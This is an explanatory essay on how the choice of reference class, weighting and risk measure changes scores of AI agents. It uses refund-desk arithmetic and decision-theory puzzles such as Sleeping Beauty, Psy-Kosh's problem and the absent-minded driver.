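# Choosing the reference class when scoring an AI agent's policy

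## What is scored, and over which cases

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as looking up records, calling other software, writing to people and moving money. Its behaviour is partly random and its situations vary, so a single result proves little, and evaluators average over many. Philosophers of probability call the set of cases an average covers the *reference class*. Choosing a different class can change an agent's score, or even which agent scores highest.

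Two older debates bear on the choice of reference class. Decision theorists disagree about whether to judge a person's general rule for acting or each act in light of what the person knew at the time. Statisticians worry about how to sort cases into groups and how much weight to give each group. Anyone who scores AI agents faces both problems and can easily confuse them.

### The refund desk

An online shop uses an agent to approve or refuse refund requests. The agent sees a file for each request, and the shop's screening software puts a fraud flag on some files. Researchers often test agents on similar work. In the mock shop in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the agent cannot directly refund a customer with a flagged profile or a critical risk rating, and must hand the case to a supervisor. The example here leaves out the supervisor to keep the arithmetic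 short.

Suppose 1,000 requests come in each month. Of the 900 unflagged requests, 45 are fraudulent, and of the 100 flagged requests, 60 are fraudulent. Approving a fraudulent request costs the shop the refund, say $100. Refusing an honest one costs $40 in future business, and a correct decision costs nothing.

| What the agent sees | Share of requests | Fraudulent | Average cost of approving | Average cost of refusing |
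|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flag | 90% | 5% | $5 | $38 |
| Flag | 10% | 60% | $60 | $16 |

Evaluators do put prices on both kinds of mistake, though the figures are fictional. *Argo-Bench* (2026) includes a task about delivery couriers who file false "never arrived" claims with their regular customers and split the money. Wrongly deactivating an honest courier loses about $384 of margin, while missing a fraudulent partnership costs about $140 in refunds. A false accusation is therefore the more expensive mistake in this task, unlike at the refund desk.

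### Policies, runs and deployments

An *observation* is everything the agent can see when it chooses. Real files contain many details, but we assume that only the flag bears on fraud, so we can treat the agent as having two observations, flag and no flag. Its *actions* are to approve and to refuse. A *policy* is a rule that assigns each observation an action or probabilities over actions. Examples are "approve unless there is a flag" and "refuse flagged requests and toss a coin to decide the rest".

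A language model has a policy if it tends to respond to certain files in certain ways, even if nobody has written the rule down. Changing its instructions can change that policy. In *DRIP-R* (2026), a benchmark of refund cases in which the shop's rules are ambiguous, agents with a "very helpful" persona denied requests significantly less often than agents with a "direct" one. The persona significantly affected denials in each of the four models.

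A *run* is one episode from start to outcome. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a run a "trial" and separates the outcome from the record of what the agent wrote. A booking agent may announce that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. One run can contain several decisions. The refund agent in *trajectory-judge* (2026) has eight rules to follow and can go wrong at any of them. For example, it must verify the customer, look up the order before judging it, and refund exactly the amount that the eligibility check authorised. For now, each run at the refund desk contains one decision.

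A *deployment* is a setting where someone uses the agent, with its own mix of situations. A bookshop and a dealer in expensive watches could install the same agent and send it very different shares of flagged requests. "The same agent" means more than the same language model. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, treats the evaluated unit as a whole configuration, including the model, prompts, tools, stopping rule and resource budget. A claim about the model alone would need further evidence, such as tests of several models in several configurations.

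### The conditional score and the aggregate score

The *conditional score* of an action, Q(a, o), is the expected payoff of action a given that the agent observed o. With costs counted as negative payoffs, Q(refuse, flag) is −$16 and Q(approve, flag) is −$60.

The *aggregate score* belongs to a policy:

V(π) = Σₒ P(o) × Q(π(o), o)

Here π is the policy, π(o) is the action it gives at observation o, P(o) is the probability of that observation, and the sum runs over all observations. If the policy gives probabilities over actions instead of a single action, the average of Q under those probabilities replaces Q(π(o), o). An evaluator can calculate V before any request arrives, and decision theorists call this the *ex ante* view. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, describe it as the question of what the agent would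 have wanted to commit to before it faced the decision problem.

At the refund desk, approving everything scores 0.9 × (−$5) + 0.1 × (−$60), or −$10.50 per request. Approving unless there is a flag scores −$6.10, refusing everything scores −$35.80, and approving only flagged requests scores −$40.20. The conditional scores lead to the same best policy, since approving is better without a flag and refusing is better with one. The two methods agree only under certain conditions, which the refund desk meets.

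One of them is in the formula, which treats P(o) as given. That is reasonable if the shop's fraudsters don't react to the agent's policy. If they learned that the agent approves everything, the share of flagged requests would presumably rise, and P(o) would depend on the policy.

The expected payoff of an action is an average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, but there are two main views on which probabilities to use. *Evidential decision theory* uses the probability of each outcome given that the agent performs the action, so it counts everything the action is a sign of, including facts the action does nothing to bring about. *Causal decision theory* counts only what the action would bring about. Facts the action can't influence, such as a prediction somebody has already made, have the same probability whichever action the agent takes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of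 Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* contrasts auspicious acts with efficacious ones, and adds that an act is often both.

An evaluator who scores single actions has to choose, at least implicitly, between evidential and causal expected value. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, considers an overseer who rewards an agent for each action a according to the expected value of some utility U. The overseer can compute the evidential value, E[U | a], or the causal value, E[U | do(a)], where do(a) means setting the action from outside. At the refund desk the two values are equal, because refusing a request does not make the customer a fraudster, and once the agent has seen the file, its refusal is no further evidence that the customer is one.

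### Two questions that are easy to run together

An evaluator must decide whether to judge the whole policy or each choice, and also which cases to group together and how to weight them. Making one of these decisions does not settle the other.

A manager who judges one refusal of a flagged request by what the agent could see must still decide which other requests it resembles. Among all flagged requests, 60% are fraudulent, so refusing was right. But suppose the files also showed how long each customer had been with the shop, and only 20% of flagged requests from customers of ten years or more were fraudulent. In that narrower class, refusing costs $32 on average and approving costs $20, so the same refusal looks like a mistake. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

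The manager now compares two agents by their whole policies. The lenient agent approves every request, while the strict one refuses every flagged request and, at random, one in five of the others.

| | No flag | Flag | Shop's own mix (90/10) | Equal weight for each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient agent | −$5.00 | −$60.00 | −$10.50 | −$32.50 |
| Strict agent | −$11.60 | −$16.00 | −$12.04 | −$13.80 |

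The lenient agent wins on the shop's own mix and loses badly when the two groups count equally, although the manager judged whole policies both times. Both calculations are correct, but they have different *estimands*, the statistical term for the exact quantity that a reported score estimates. The estimands differ because the calculations use different *target mixes*, the stated shares of each kind of case in the population that the score should describe.

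Every benchmark has such weights. *AlphaEval* (2026) weights its six occupational domains equally, on the principle that an agent fit for production must be competent in all of them. Human resources has 11 tasks, while procurement and operations has 23, so one human-resources task affects the total about twice as much as one procurement task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) is a statistical study of work by the research group METR on how long a task AI systems can complete. It compares three schemes: equal weight for each task, equal weight for each family of similar tasks, and a compromise that METR uses, based on the square root of the family's size. It treats the choice among them as a choice of which distribution of problems to average over.

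Designers also set the mix when they decide which cases to write. The customer-service benchmark in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) has 112 cases. The company owes the customer the remedy in 64 of them and is right to deny it in the other 48, which lets the researchers check whether agents and judges can tell a justified denial from a false one. An agent that granted every request would be right in 57% of these cases, compared with 89.5% at the refund desk.

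Even when the questions are fixed and equally weighted, a score can be read in two ways. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions on the list, from generalized accuracy, which covers the wider population of similar questions. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because the estimate for the wider population also depends on which questions happened to be chosen, which adds uncertainty.

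The word "policy" can confuse the unit being scored with the class of cases it is scored over. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, recommends imagining that 1,000 different users send the same message, and describes the model's decisions as "more like policies than individual choices". But the exercise holds one observation fixed and averages over everyone who might plausibly have sent it, so in the terms above it gives a conditional score, with all plausible senders as its reference class. An aggregate score would also sum over other messages. Anthropic comes closer to an aggregate score when it recommends thinking in broad policies about users who split a harmful task into innocuous-looking pieces, since a reply to any one piece may look harmless.

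### What the score is for

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that evaluators first decide why they are evaluating, because the purpose shapes every later decision, including the scoring. The guidance comes from NAAIMES, an international network of nine countries and the European Union that works on measuring AI. It is mainly about testing language models, but this recommendation also applies to agents.

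A buyer *choosing between agents* wants to know which would do better on its own requests, so its own mix of requests is the natural reference class, and every candidate should face the same kinds of case. NIST lists procurement among the decisions that evaluations inform, but a public leaderboard uses one mix for all its readers. Huang discusses two coding agents with success rates of 0.792 and 0.788 on 500 software-repair tasks, a difference of two tasks. These rates don't determine which agent would lead if each software project counted equally, and a buyer with one large project may not care about either average.

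For a *release decision*, the level of the score matters more than the ranking, because the best of five refund agents may still lose the shop too much money. The reference class is the traffic the developer expects after release, including rare and expensive cases. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) argues that an evaluation's reliability depends, among other things, on whether practitioners want a ranking or an absolute score. The unit being scored may also change from one run to several. Where customers expect the same good service every time, Anthropic suggests measuring how often an agent succeeds in several runs in a row. An agent that succeeds in 75% of single runs succeeds in three in a row only about 42% of the time.

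Engineers looking for faults want small, targeted reference classes. Anthropic advises teams to begin with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. Such a set helps engineers fix faults but is close to useless for estimating how often the agent fails in ordinary work, because each task was chosen after something had gone wrong.

Scores used in training change the agent, so gaps in the reference class affect how it behaves. Anthropic warns that a team that tests only whether an agent searches the web when it should may end up with an agent that searches for almost everything. Similarly, a refund agent trained only on fraudulent requests would have no reason to approve any request. Its training cases need to include honest requests too, though not necessarily in the same proportion as the shop receives them.

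Oesterheld points out that reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent by rewarding it, usually selects policies instead of single actions, because an action's value usually depends on how the agent will handle later situations. Even when an action can be evaluated on its own, the policy someone would choose in advance sometimes calls for a different action from the one that scores best once the situation arises.

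## When scoring the policy and scoring each choice agree

At the refund desk, choosing the best action for each kind of file also gave the best policy. A second shop with rounder numbers shows why. There, 80% of requests carry no flag, and approving one earns $5 on average because satisfied customers come back. The other 20% carry a flag, and approving one loses $15 on average. Refusing a request neither earns nor loses money.

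| Policy | From unflagged requests | From flagged requests | Aggregate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 0.8 × $5 = $4 | 0.2 × (−$15) = −$3 | $1 |
| Approve unless there is a flag | $4 | $0 | $4 |
| Refuse everything | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Approve only flagged requests | $0 | −$3 | −$3 |

The policy "Approve unless there is a flag" scores highest, at $4 per request. Its choices are also best when scored one at a time, since approving an unflagged request is worth $5 and refusing it $0, while approving a flagged request is worth −$15 and refusing it $0. Each of the two middle columns depends on only one choice, so an evaluator can pick the best entry in each column separately and add them up.

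### The conditions and the proof

The same reasoning works for any number of observations and actions if five conditions hold:

1. The payoff at an observation depends only on the action the agent takes there.
2. The policy does not change how often each observation occurs.
3. Each run contains one decision.
4. The evaluator allows every policy, including those that treat two observations differently.
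5. The score is an expected payoff.

The earlier formula for the aggregate score V then applies, with the same P(o) and Q(a, o) for every policy. Let π* be a policy that takes an action with the highest conditional score at every observation, and let π be any rival. The difference between them is

V(π*) − V(π) = Σₒ P(o) × [Q(π*(o), o) − Q(π(o), o)]

Each bracketed term is nonnegative because π* takes the best action at each observation. The probabilities are also nonnegative, so the sum is nonnegative and no rival policy scores higher than π*. A rival can't do better by randomizing, because an average of several actions' conditional scores can't exceed the highest of them.

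The converse also holds, except at observations with probability zero, where the agent's action doesn't affect V. A policy that takes a worse action at an observation with positive probability gets a strictly lower total, so any policy with the top aggregate score is also best at every observation that can occur. Evaluators run into the exception when a test set lacks some kind of case. On a set with no flagged requests, "approve everything" and "approve unless there is a flag" get the same score, though one of them will lose $15 on every flagged request once deployed.

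### The sure-thing principle and decision trees

The idea behind the proof is older than its use in scoring software. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954) describes a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and believes the next presidential election matters to its value. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would, so he buys without knowing. Savage calls this the *sure-thing principle*. Formally, if two acts have the same consequences unless some event occurs, changing those shared consequences must not change which act the person prefers.

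Savage then considers someone who will learn whether an event has occurred before choosing between two acts. This person has four plans: two that use the same act in both cases, and two that use one act if the event has occurred and the other if it hasn't. If the event is a flag and the acts are approving and refusing, the plans are the four rows of the table above. Savage proves that a plan can be the best of the four only if it uses the better act given the event. The proof needs only a consistent ranking of acts and the formal sure-thing postulate, not probabilities or dollar amounts.

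On this view, choosing a policy is a single decision made in advance. Savage summarizes the view with the proverb "Look before you leap" and contrasts it with the advice to cross a bridge when you come to it. He admits that people cannot plan everything in advance, even for a picnic or a game of chess. Under the five conditions, an agent does no worse by making each choice when it comes up than by planning them all in advance.

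Scoring each choice also takes much less work than scoring every policy. In Savage's example, a shopper can buy 0, 1, 2 or 3 pounds of grapes. The shopper doesn't know their quality but first gets a clue, such as a taste. The clue has five possible results, so there are 4⁵ = 1,024 policies. Savage instead compares the four quantities at each result and finds the best policy, which is to buy 0, 1, 1, 2 or 3 pounds as the clue improves. This policy is worth about 1.26 units of utility, while the best fixed quantity, one pound, is worth 1.

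*Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer 2000, first published in 1961) begins its general theory with two basic modes of analysis. In the *normal form*, the analyst lists every policy and picks the one with the highest expected utility. In the *extensive form*, the analyst starts from the last decision, replaces it with the value of its best option, and works back to the beginning. *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence* (Huntley and Troffaes 2011) attributes the equivalence of the two forms under expected utility to Raiffa and Schlaifer, and cites later work in which it fails without expected utility.

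Huntley and Troffaes use *subtree perfectness* to mean that the solution to part of a problem doesn't depend on the larger problem around it. Suppose someone plans to turn down scones and then choose ice cream over cake. If the same person would choose cake when nobody had mentioned scones, the plan lacks subtree perfectness. An evaluator who scores single choices assumes this property.

### One rule for every request

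Suppose a regulator forbids the second shop to act on its flags, so the agent must treat all requests alike. Approving everything scores $1 per request and refusing everything scores $0, so approving everything is the better policy. Judged case by case, though, the agent is wrong about every flagged request, a fifth of the total. Marking it down for those approvals would blame it for the regulator's rule. The right comparison is with the best policy the rule allows, since the rule itself lowers the best possible score from $4 to $1. Savage's shopper would have a similar problem if she had to fix the quantity in advance. One pound is the best fixed amount, but it is wrong after three of the five clues.

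If the agent cannot see the flags, the two methods agree. Every file looks the same to the agent, so it has only one observation, and approving has a conditional score of $1. The methods disagree only when the evaluator sorts cases by a fact that the agent can't see or may not use.

A limit on the total number of refusals also makes the choices depend on each other. If the shop's complaints staff can handle refusals of at most 10% of requests, the best policy refuses a random half of the flagged requests and approves everything else. It scores $4 − 0.1 × $15, or $2.50. Refusing any single flagged request would have been better than approving it, but refusing them all would exceed the limit.

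### A policy that changes the mix

Remove the rule and the limit, and suppose that each flagged request takes $10 of staff time whatever the agent decides. Refusing a flagged request then scores −$10 and approving it scores −$25, so refusing is still better by $15. Suppose also that approving unflagged requests attracts fraudsters until half of all requests are flagged. "Approve unless there is a flag" then scores 0.5 × $5 − 0.5 × $10, or −$2.50. Refusing everything keeps the flagged share at 20% and scores 0.2 × (−$10), or −$2. The policy that takes the better action on each request therefore scores worse than refusing everything. Comparing actions within each group doesn't show this, because the staff cost is the same for both actions. Huntley and Troffaes exclude such cases by assuming that the decision does not affect the events.

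The proof also fails if someone predicts the agent's choice and acts on the prediction, since the payoff at one observation may then depend on what the agent would do at another. The proof needs changes when a run contains several decisions, because an early action can determine what the agent sees next.

### Scores that weigh the worst outcomes

Some evaluators want to give rare disasters more weight than they get in an average. A common measure is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average of the worst share of outcomes, such as the worst 10%. CVaR equals the mean when the share is 100% and approaches the worst possible outcome as the share shrinks to zero (Gagne and Dayan, 2021, *Two steps to risk sensitivity*).

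Suppose an evaluator's score is the mean outcome plus twice the average of the worst 10% of outcomes. In 90% of runs, the agent receives observation A and can either take a safe action that yields $0 or take a gamble that wins $10 with probability 95% and loses $20 with probability 5%. In the other 10%, it receives observation B, and every action loses $100.

| | Mean | Average of worst 10% | Score |
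|---|---|---|---|
| Given A, play safe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Given A, gamble | 8.50 | −5 | −1.50 |
| All runs, play safe at A | −10 | −100 | −210 |
| All runs, gamble at A | −2.35 | −100 | −202.35 |

Playing safe has the better conditional score at A, but the policy that gambles has the better aggregate score. Given A, the worst tenth of the gamble's outcomes is half $20 losses and half $10 wins, averaging −$5. Over all runs, the $100 losses at B fill the worst tenth, so none of the gamble's losses are included and only the gamble's higher mean affects the comparison.

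If the outcome at B scored 0, playing safe would score 0 over all runs and gambling would score −10.35. Changing the outcome at B, where the agent has no influence, thus reverses the ranking of two policies that differ only at A, which violates the sure-thing principle.

Choosing the reference class needs more care when an evaluator ranks agents by a tail score, because adding cases in which every agent does equally badly can change the ranking. Adding such cases can't change a ranking by mean payoff. For example, if a test set contains many unavoidable disasters, a gambling agent can outrank a cautious one on a tail score.

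### Whether the conflict discredits the score

People's preferences often conflict with the sure-thing principle in a similar way. In a problem from the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer $500,000 for sure to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. Savage at first had both preferences. He then pictured each option as a lottery with 100 tickets. Within each pair, 89 tickets pay the same whichever option he picks, and the other 11 offer the same choice in both pairs. He reversed his second preference and concluded that he had corrected an error.

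Others would rather give up the principle, or its counterpart for known probabilities, called *independence*. Under independence, if someone prefers X to Y, mixing each with the same chance of Z should not change the preference. Seidenfeld (1988), in *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"*, compared giving up independence with giving up *ordering*, the requirement that a person can rank any two options. According to an *Editors' Note* on the exchange that followed, Seidenfeld argued that giving up independence leads to incoherent sequences of choices, while one particular way of giving up ordering does not. The philosopher Edward McClennen was willing to give up independence, and the economist Peter Hammond defended both independence and ordering.

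Part of the dispute was over Seidenfeld's assumption that swapping a later option for an equally good one leaves a plan as acceptable as before. In *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents*, Rabinowicz recounts the natural complaint that this assumption begs the question against critics of independence. Seidenfeld offered a separate proof of the assumption, but Rabinowicz contested that proof.

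*The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* (Gustafsson, 2020) gives an argument that avoids that assumption for preferences like those in Allais's problem. The argument also applies to the tail score above. A fair coin is tossed before the agent learns whether it faces A or B. After heads, B costs $100, and the agent will play safe at A unless it pays $1 to gamble. After tails, B costs nothing, and the agent will gamble at A unless it pays $1 to play safe. After heads, paying scores −205.35 and not paying scores −210. After tails, paying scores −3 and not paying scores −10.35. An agent that maximises the tail score after the toss therefore pays in either case. An agent that never pays has the same chances of the same outcomes, except that each outcome is $1 better, so never paying has a higher tail score before the toss.

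*On The Independence Axiom*, a forum essay, defends agents that violate independence. It notes that Hammond's argument assumes that people carry out their plans and that each choice depends only on what is still possible. McClennen's *resolute* agent rejects the second assumption. It picks the best plan before the toss and keeps to it, so it never pays the pointless dollar. A *sophisticated* agent predicts its own later choices and plans around them, but may end up with a plan that looked worse at the outset.

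The resolute defence suits an evaluator who compares fixed policies, because nobody needs to apply the score again partway through. It doesn't justify grading single choices by the same tail score, which would favour playing safe at A even though the overall ranking favours the gamble. It also makes the starting point matter, because tail scores for one run, one month or all customers together can favour different policies. The evaluator therefore has to say which of these the score covers.

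### Ways to keep rare disasters in view

Engineers and financial mathematicians call a score *time consistent* if it avoids such conflicts between stages. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) defines the idea for sequences of costs. If two sequences have the same cost now, and the first is no riskier than the second from the next stage on, then the first must be no riskier overall. CVaR fails this test. *Optimal Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk in Continuous Time* (2015) notes that the best strategy chosen today for tomorrow may no longer be best tomorrow. *Safety-Aware Optimal Control of Stochastic Systems Using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2018) describes two main remedies: committing to a strategy at the start, or using a conditional version of the risk measure.

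Gagne and Dayan show how commitment works in a small example. An agent has a 90% chance of earning 2 and a 10% chance of reaching a state where it must choose between a certain 0 and a gamble with a 90% chance of winning 1 and a 10% chance of losing 2. If plans are scored at the start by their average over the worst 10% of outcomes, gambling scores 0.7 and taking the 0 scores 0. Once the agent reaches that state, the worst 10% of the gamble's outcomes is a loss of 2, so an agent that still scores by the worst 10% abandons its plan to gamble. A committed agent should instead average over everything that can happen from that state, because reaching it was already the worst 10% of outcomes.

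The level must therefore change during the run. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) reports that a suitable sequence of levels exists for CVaR under technical conditions, but that deriving it is not trivial. The action needed can also depend on the starting level. In an example from *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025), agents that start at the 25%, 50% and 75% levels reach the same state with the same current level, yet need three different actions.

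A *nested* score works backwards like the extensive form, replacing each later stage with its own tail score. It is time consistent, but its caution builds up over the stages. In a longer version of Gagne and Dayan's example, an agent using a nested score accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid an extremely small chance of losing 5. *Distributional Deep Hedging* (2026) adds that a nested score usually depends on how often a trader adjusts a portfolio. For an AI agent, dividing the same run into more steps could likewise change the score.

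Time consistency alone is also weak evidence that a score measures the right thing. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) shows how to construct conditional risk measures that make a policy time consistent if no other policy uniformly beats it, so an evaluator could justify many policies this way.

The *entropic* score avoids the conflict between single choices and policies without nesting. For a payoff X it is −(1/β) × ln E[e^(−βX)], where a larger β gives more weight to bad outcomes. Ranking policies by this score is the same as ranking them by the expected value of −e^(−βX), so the proof above applies once −e^(−βX) replaces the payoff. *Distributional Deep Hedging* cites a result that only entropic scores are time consistent among those that depend only on the distribution of outcomes, rise by $1 when every outcome does, and respond to any chance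 of loss. *Beyond Expectation* (2026) shows that when later rewards are discounted, exact step-by-step calculation requires multiplying β by the discount factor at each step.

Evaluators with one decision per run can take the simpler option of giving each bad outcome more weight. If every dollar lost counts as eleven, the gamble at A scores 9.5 − 11, or −1.5, the same as under the tail score. Over all runs, playing safe now scores −110 and gambling scores −111.35, so playing safe scores higher whether evaluators score the choice at A or the whole policy. But no such weight guarantees that a policy will meet a limit like "at most one run in a thousand may lose more than $10,000", which restricts the whole policy, as the limit on refusals did.

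### A checklist for evaluators

1. List what the agent can see and is allowed to use when it chooses, and group the cases accordingly. If a rule or a budget restricts the agent, compare it with the best policy that the restriction permits.
2. Check that the test set contains every kind of case the agent will meet in use. A missing kind contributes nothing to the aggregate score, however badly the agent would handle it.
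3. Ask whether customers, fraudsters or anyone else could learn the policy and react to it. If they could, estimate the share of each kind of case separately for each policy.
4. Look for runs with more than one decision, and for payoffs that depend on what the agent would have done in another case.
5. Find the best action for each group, combine these actions into a policy, and calculate its aggregate score. If another permitted policy scores higher, at least one of the five conditions fails.
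6. Take a group in which all the compared policies act alike, subtract $100 from every outcome in it, and rank the policies again. If the order changes, the score is not an expected payoff. Use it only for whole policies, and state the population and the period it covers.

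## What counts as one case: decisions, runs and copies

So far each run at the refund desk has contained one decision. Now suppose a run is a customer's visit. Half the visits come from shoppers with one refund request each, and half from resellers with nine each. Two agents get the following shares of requests right.

| | Shoppers (1 request) | Resellers (9 requests) | Average per request | Average per visit |
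|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% | 90% | 87% | 75% |
| Agent B | 90% | 80% | 81% | 85% |

In 100 visits the desk handles 50 requests from shoppers and 450 from resellers, so the per-request average mostly reflects how the agent handles resellers. The per-visit average gives every visit the same weight. A is the better agent if each wrong decision costs the shop the same amount, but B is better if the shop cares equally about every customer's visit.

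Both averages are valid here because each request has its own result. When several decisions share one payoff, an average over decisions counts that payoff several times. This can easily happen when an operator runs many copies of an agent at once. Decision theorists know the problem from puzzles about people who forget things or can't talk to each other.

### Psy-Kosh's problem

In a puzzle named after Psy-Kosh, a forum user, ten people want to raise as much money as possible for a charity. An organiser puts them in separate rooms and tosses a fair coin. The organiser then randomly picks one person to be a "decider" if the coin lands heads, or nine if it lands tails. The organiser tells each person only whether they are a decider, and asks every decider to say "yea" or "nay". If all the deciders say "nay", the charity gets $700 whichever way the coin landed. If they all say "yea", it gets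 $100 after heads and $1,000 after tails. If they disagree, it gets nothing.

Before the toss, the group should agree on "nay". That earns $700 for certain, while "yea" earns 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $1,000, or $550 on average. Randomizing doesn't help. If everyone says "yea" with probability p, the expected donation is

½(700 − 600p) + ½(1,000p⁹ + 700(1 − p)⁹)

This is a convex function of p, so its highest value lies at p = 0 or p = 1.

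A given person becomes a decider 90% of the time after tails and 10% of the time after heads, so learning that they are a decider raises their probability of tails from 50% to 90%. "Yea" now seems to be worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100, or $910, against $700 for "nay". Every decider can reason this way, and if they all do, the charity gets $550 on average instead of $700.

The 90% is correct, and $910 is the correct average per decision. If everybody says "yea" in one heads run and one tails run, a log with one row per decision would have ten rows. One would show $100 and nine would show $1,000, for a mean of $910. But those nine rows all record the same $1,000 payment, so the two runs raised $1,100 in total, or $550 each on average.

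Dividing each donation among the deciders who share it removes the error. After tails, each decider gets credit for a ninth of the money. "Yea" is then worth 0.9 × $111.11 + 0.1 × $100, or $110 per decision, and "nay" is worth 0.9 × $77.78 + 0.1 × $700, or $140. A run contains five decisions on average, so the values per run are $550 and $700, as before.

A decider could also treat the other people's choices as fixed and ask only whether to change their own. The table gives the expected donation in each case, using a 90% probability of tails.

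| What the others say if asked | This decider says "yea" | This decider says "nay" |
|---|---|---|
| "Yea" | $910 | $70 |
| "Nay" | $10 | $700 |

Answering differently from the others is a disaster whether they say "yea" or "nay". Both policies are therefore stable, and checking one choice at a time can't show which is better. The argument for "yea" compares the top left cell with the bottom right one, which changes everybody's choice together. An evidential decision theorist may allow that, because a decider who reasons like the others can treat their own choice as evidence of what the others will choose. But the effect of a joint change is a fact about whole runs, and over whole runs "nay" is better by $150.

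### Sleeping Beauty

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, one person makes the repeated judgements. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday, wake her on Monday, and put her back to sleep with a drug that erases her memory of waking. They then toss a fair coin and wake her again on Tuesday only if it lands tails. Beauty knows all this. The problem is how confident she should be, when she wakes, that the coin lands heads.

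Kierland and Monton (2003), in *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs*, score her answer by its squared error. If her credence in heads is p, the error is (1 − p)² after heads and p² after tails. A tails run contains two errors, which an evaluator can either add or average:

Expected total error = ½(1 − p)² + ½ × 2p²

Expected average error = ½(1 − p)² + ½p²

| Credence in heads | Expected total error | Expected average error |
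|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| 1/2 | 0.375 | 0.250 |

The total error is lowest at 1/3. The average error is lowest at 1/2, but only if the evaluator averages within each run first. A thousand runs produce about 1,500 awakenings, of which 500 belong to heads runs. An evaluator who takes the mean of all 1,500 errors is dividing the total by a constant, so the best answer is still 1/3. The forum post *Sleeping Beauty* gives a small example in which one experiment lands heads and the next lands tails, leaving three errors to combine.

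Anyone who grades an AI agent's probability estimates faces the same choice when the number of questions depends on the answer. For example, a monitoring agent might have to estimate the chance of a fault every time an alarm goes off, and alarms go off more often when there is a fault. Pooling the estimates then favours an agent that leans towards "fault", and averaging within each incident first removes that advantage.

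Kierland and Monton find no conclusive argument for minimizing either total or average error, and think both goals are permissible. Someone who wants all her opinions to be accurate should add the errors, while someone who cares only about her present opinion, but doesn't know which awakening this is, should average them. But when the coin decides whether God creates a duplicate of Beauty, they favour 1/2 because, as a judge of the evidence, she need not care about another person's errors. That reason doesn't apply to a company that deploys a thousand copies of an agent, because all the copies' errors affect the company.

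Philosophers still disagree about how confident Beauty should be that the coin landed heads. *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (Ackermans, 2026) reports that most published positions favour 1/3, and argues against David Lewis's defence of 1/2. Suppose Beauty has a lucid dream on both mornings, whichever way the coin lands. In the dream she still has no reason to move from 1/2, but she thinks it might be Tuesday and the coin might have landed heads. Waking up rules out that combination, so her credence in heads should fall below 1/2. If she gave equal credence to all four combinations of day and coin, it falls to 1/3.

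An evaluator can avoid the dispute about belief by asking what Beauty should do, as Armstrong (2017) does in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*. At every awakening, Beauty can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin lands tails. If she buys at price x, she loses x after heads and makes 1 − x at each of the two awakenings after tails. Her expected total profit is ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½x, which is positive when x is below £2/3. If each run is scored by its average profit per awakening, the expected score is ½(1 − x) − ½x, which is positive only when x is below £1/2.

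For a company's money, the sum is the right figure, because the second £1 is worth as much as the first. Tails runs therefore count double here, whereas Psy-Kosh's problem had only one donation to count. But the number of awakenings should still enter the calculation only once. If Beauty raised the probability of tails to 2/3 because tails runs have more awakenings, and then also doubled the profit because she'll buy twice, she would pay up to £0.80. At that price, she would lose an average of 20p per run.

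Armstrong also shows that an average depends on who is counted. If Beauty averages over her own copies and eight bystanders who never see a coupon, her highest acceptable price rises from £0.50 to about £0.64, and it approaches two-thirds of a pound as more bystanders are added. The bystanders neither gain nor lose money, but they make the size of the group almost the same after heads as after tails. An operator who reports profit per agent can get the same effect by counting idle agents.

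### The absent-minded driver

In both puzzles so far, a coin fixes the number of decisions, but an agent's own actions can also affect it. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver heading home on a highway with two exits. The driver scores 0 for taking the first exit, which leads to a disastrous area, 4 for taking the second, which leads home, and 1 for missing both and ending up at a motel. The exits look the same, and at the second the driver can't remember passing the first.

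This is a case of *imperfect recall*, which means that someone making a later decision lacks information they had at an earlier one. Piccione and Rubinstein call this special case *absentmindedness*, in which a person can't tell apart two decisions in the same run. In the refund desk's terms, the driver has a single observation that can come up twice in one run.

Always continuing gives a payoff of 1, and always exiting gives 0. If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, the expected payoff is p² + 4p(1 − p). The maximum is 4/3, at p = 2/3.

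The trouble starts on the road. Under this plan, every trip reaches the first exit and two thirds of trips reach the second. A driver who sees an exit should therefore think it is the first with probability 3/5. Now let the driver reconsider p for the rest of the trip:

(3/5)[p² + 4p(1 − p)] + (2/5)[p + 4(1 − p)]

The original p = 2/3 scores 1.6 in this formula, and p = 1/3 scores the maximum, 1.8. So the driver seems to have a reason to exit more often, even though nothing unexpected has happened. But a driver who continues with probability 1/3 on every trip earns an average of only 1, compared with 4/3 under the original plan.

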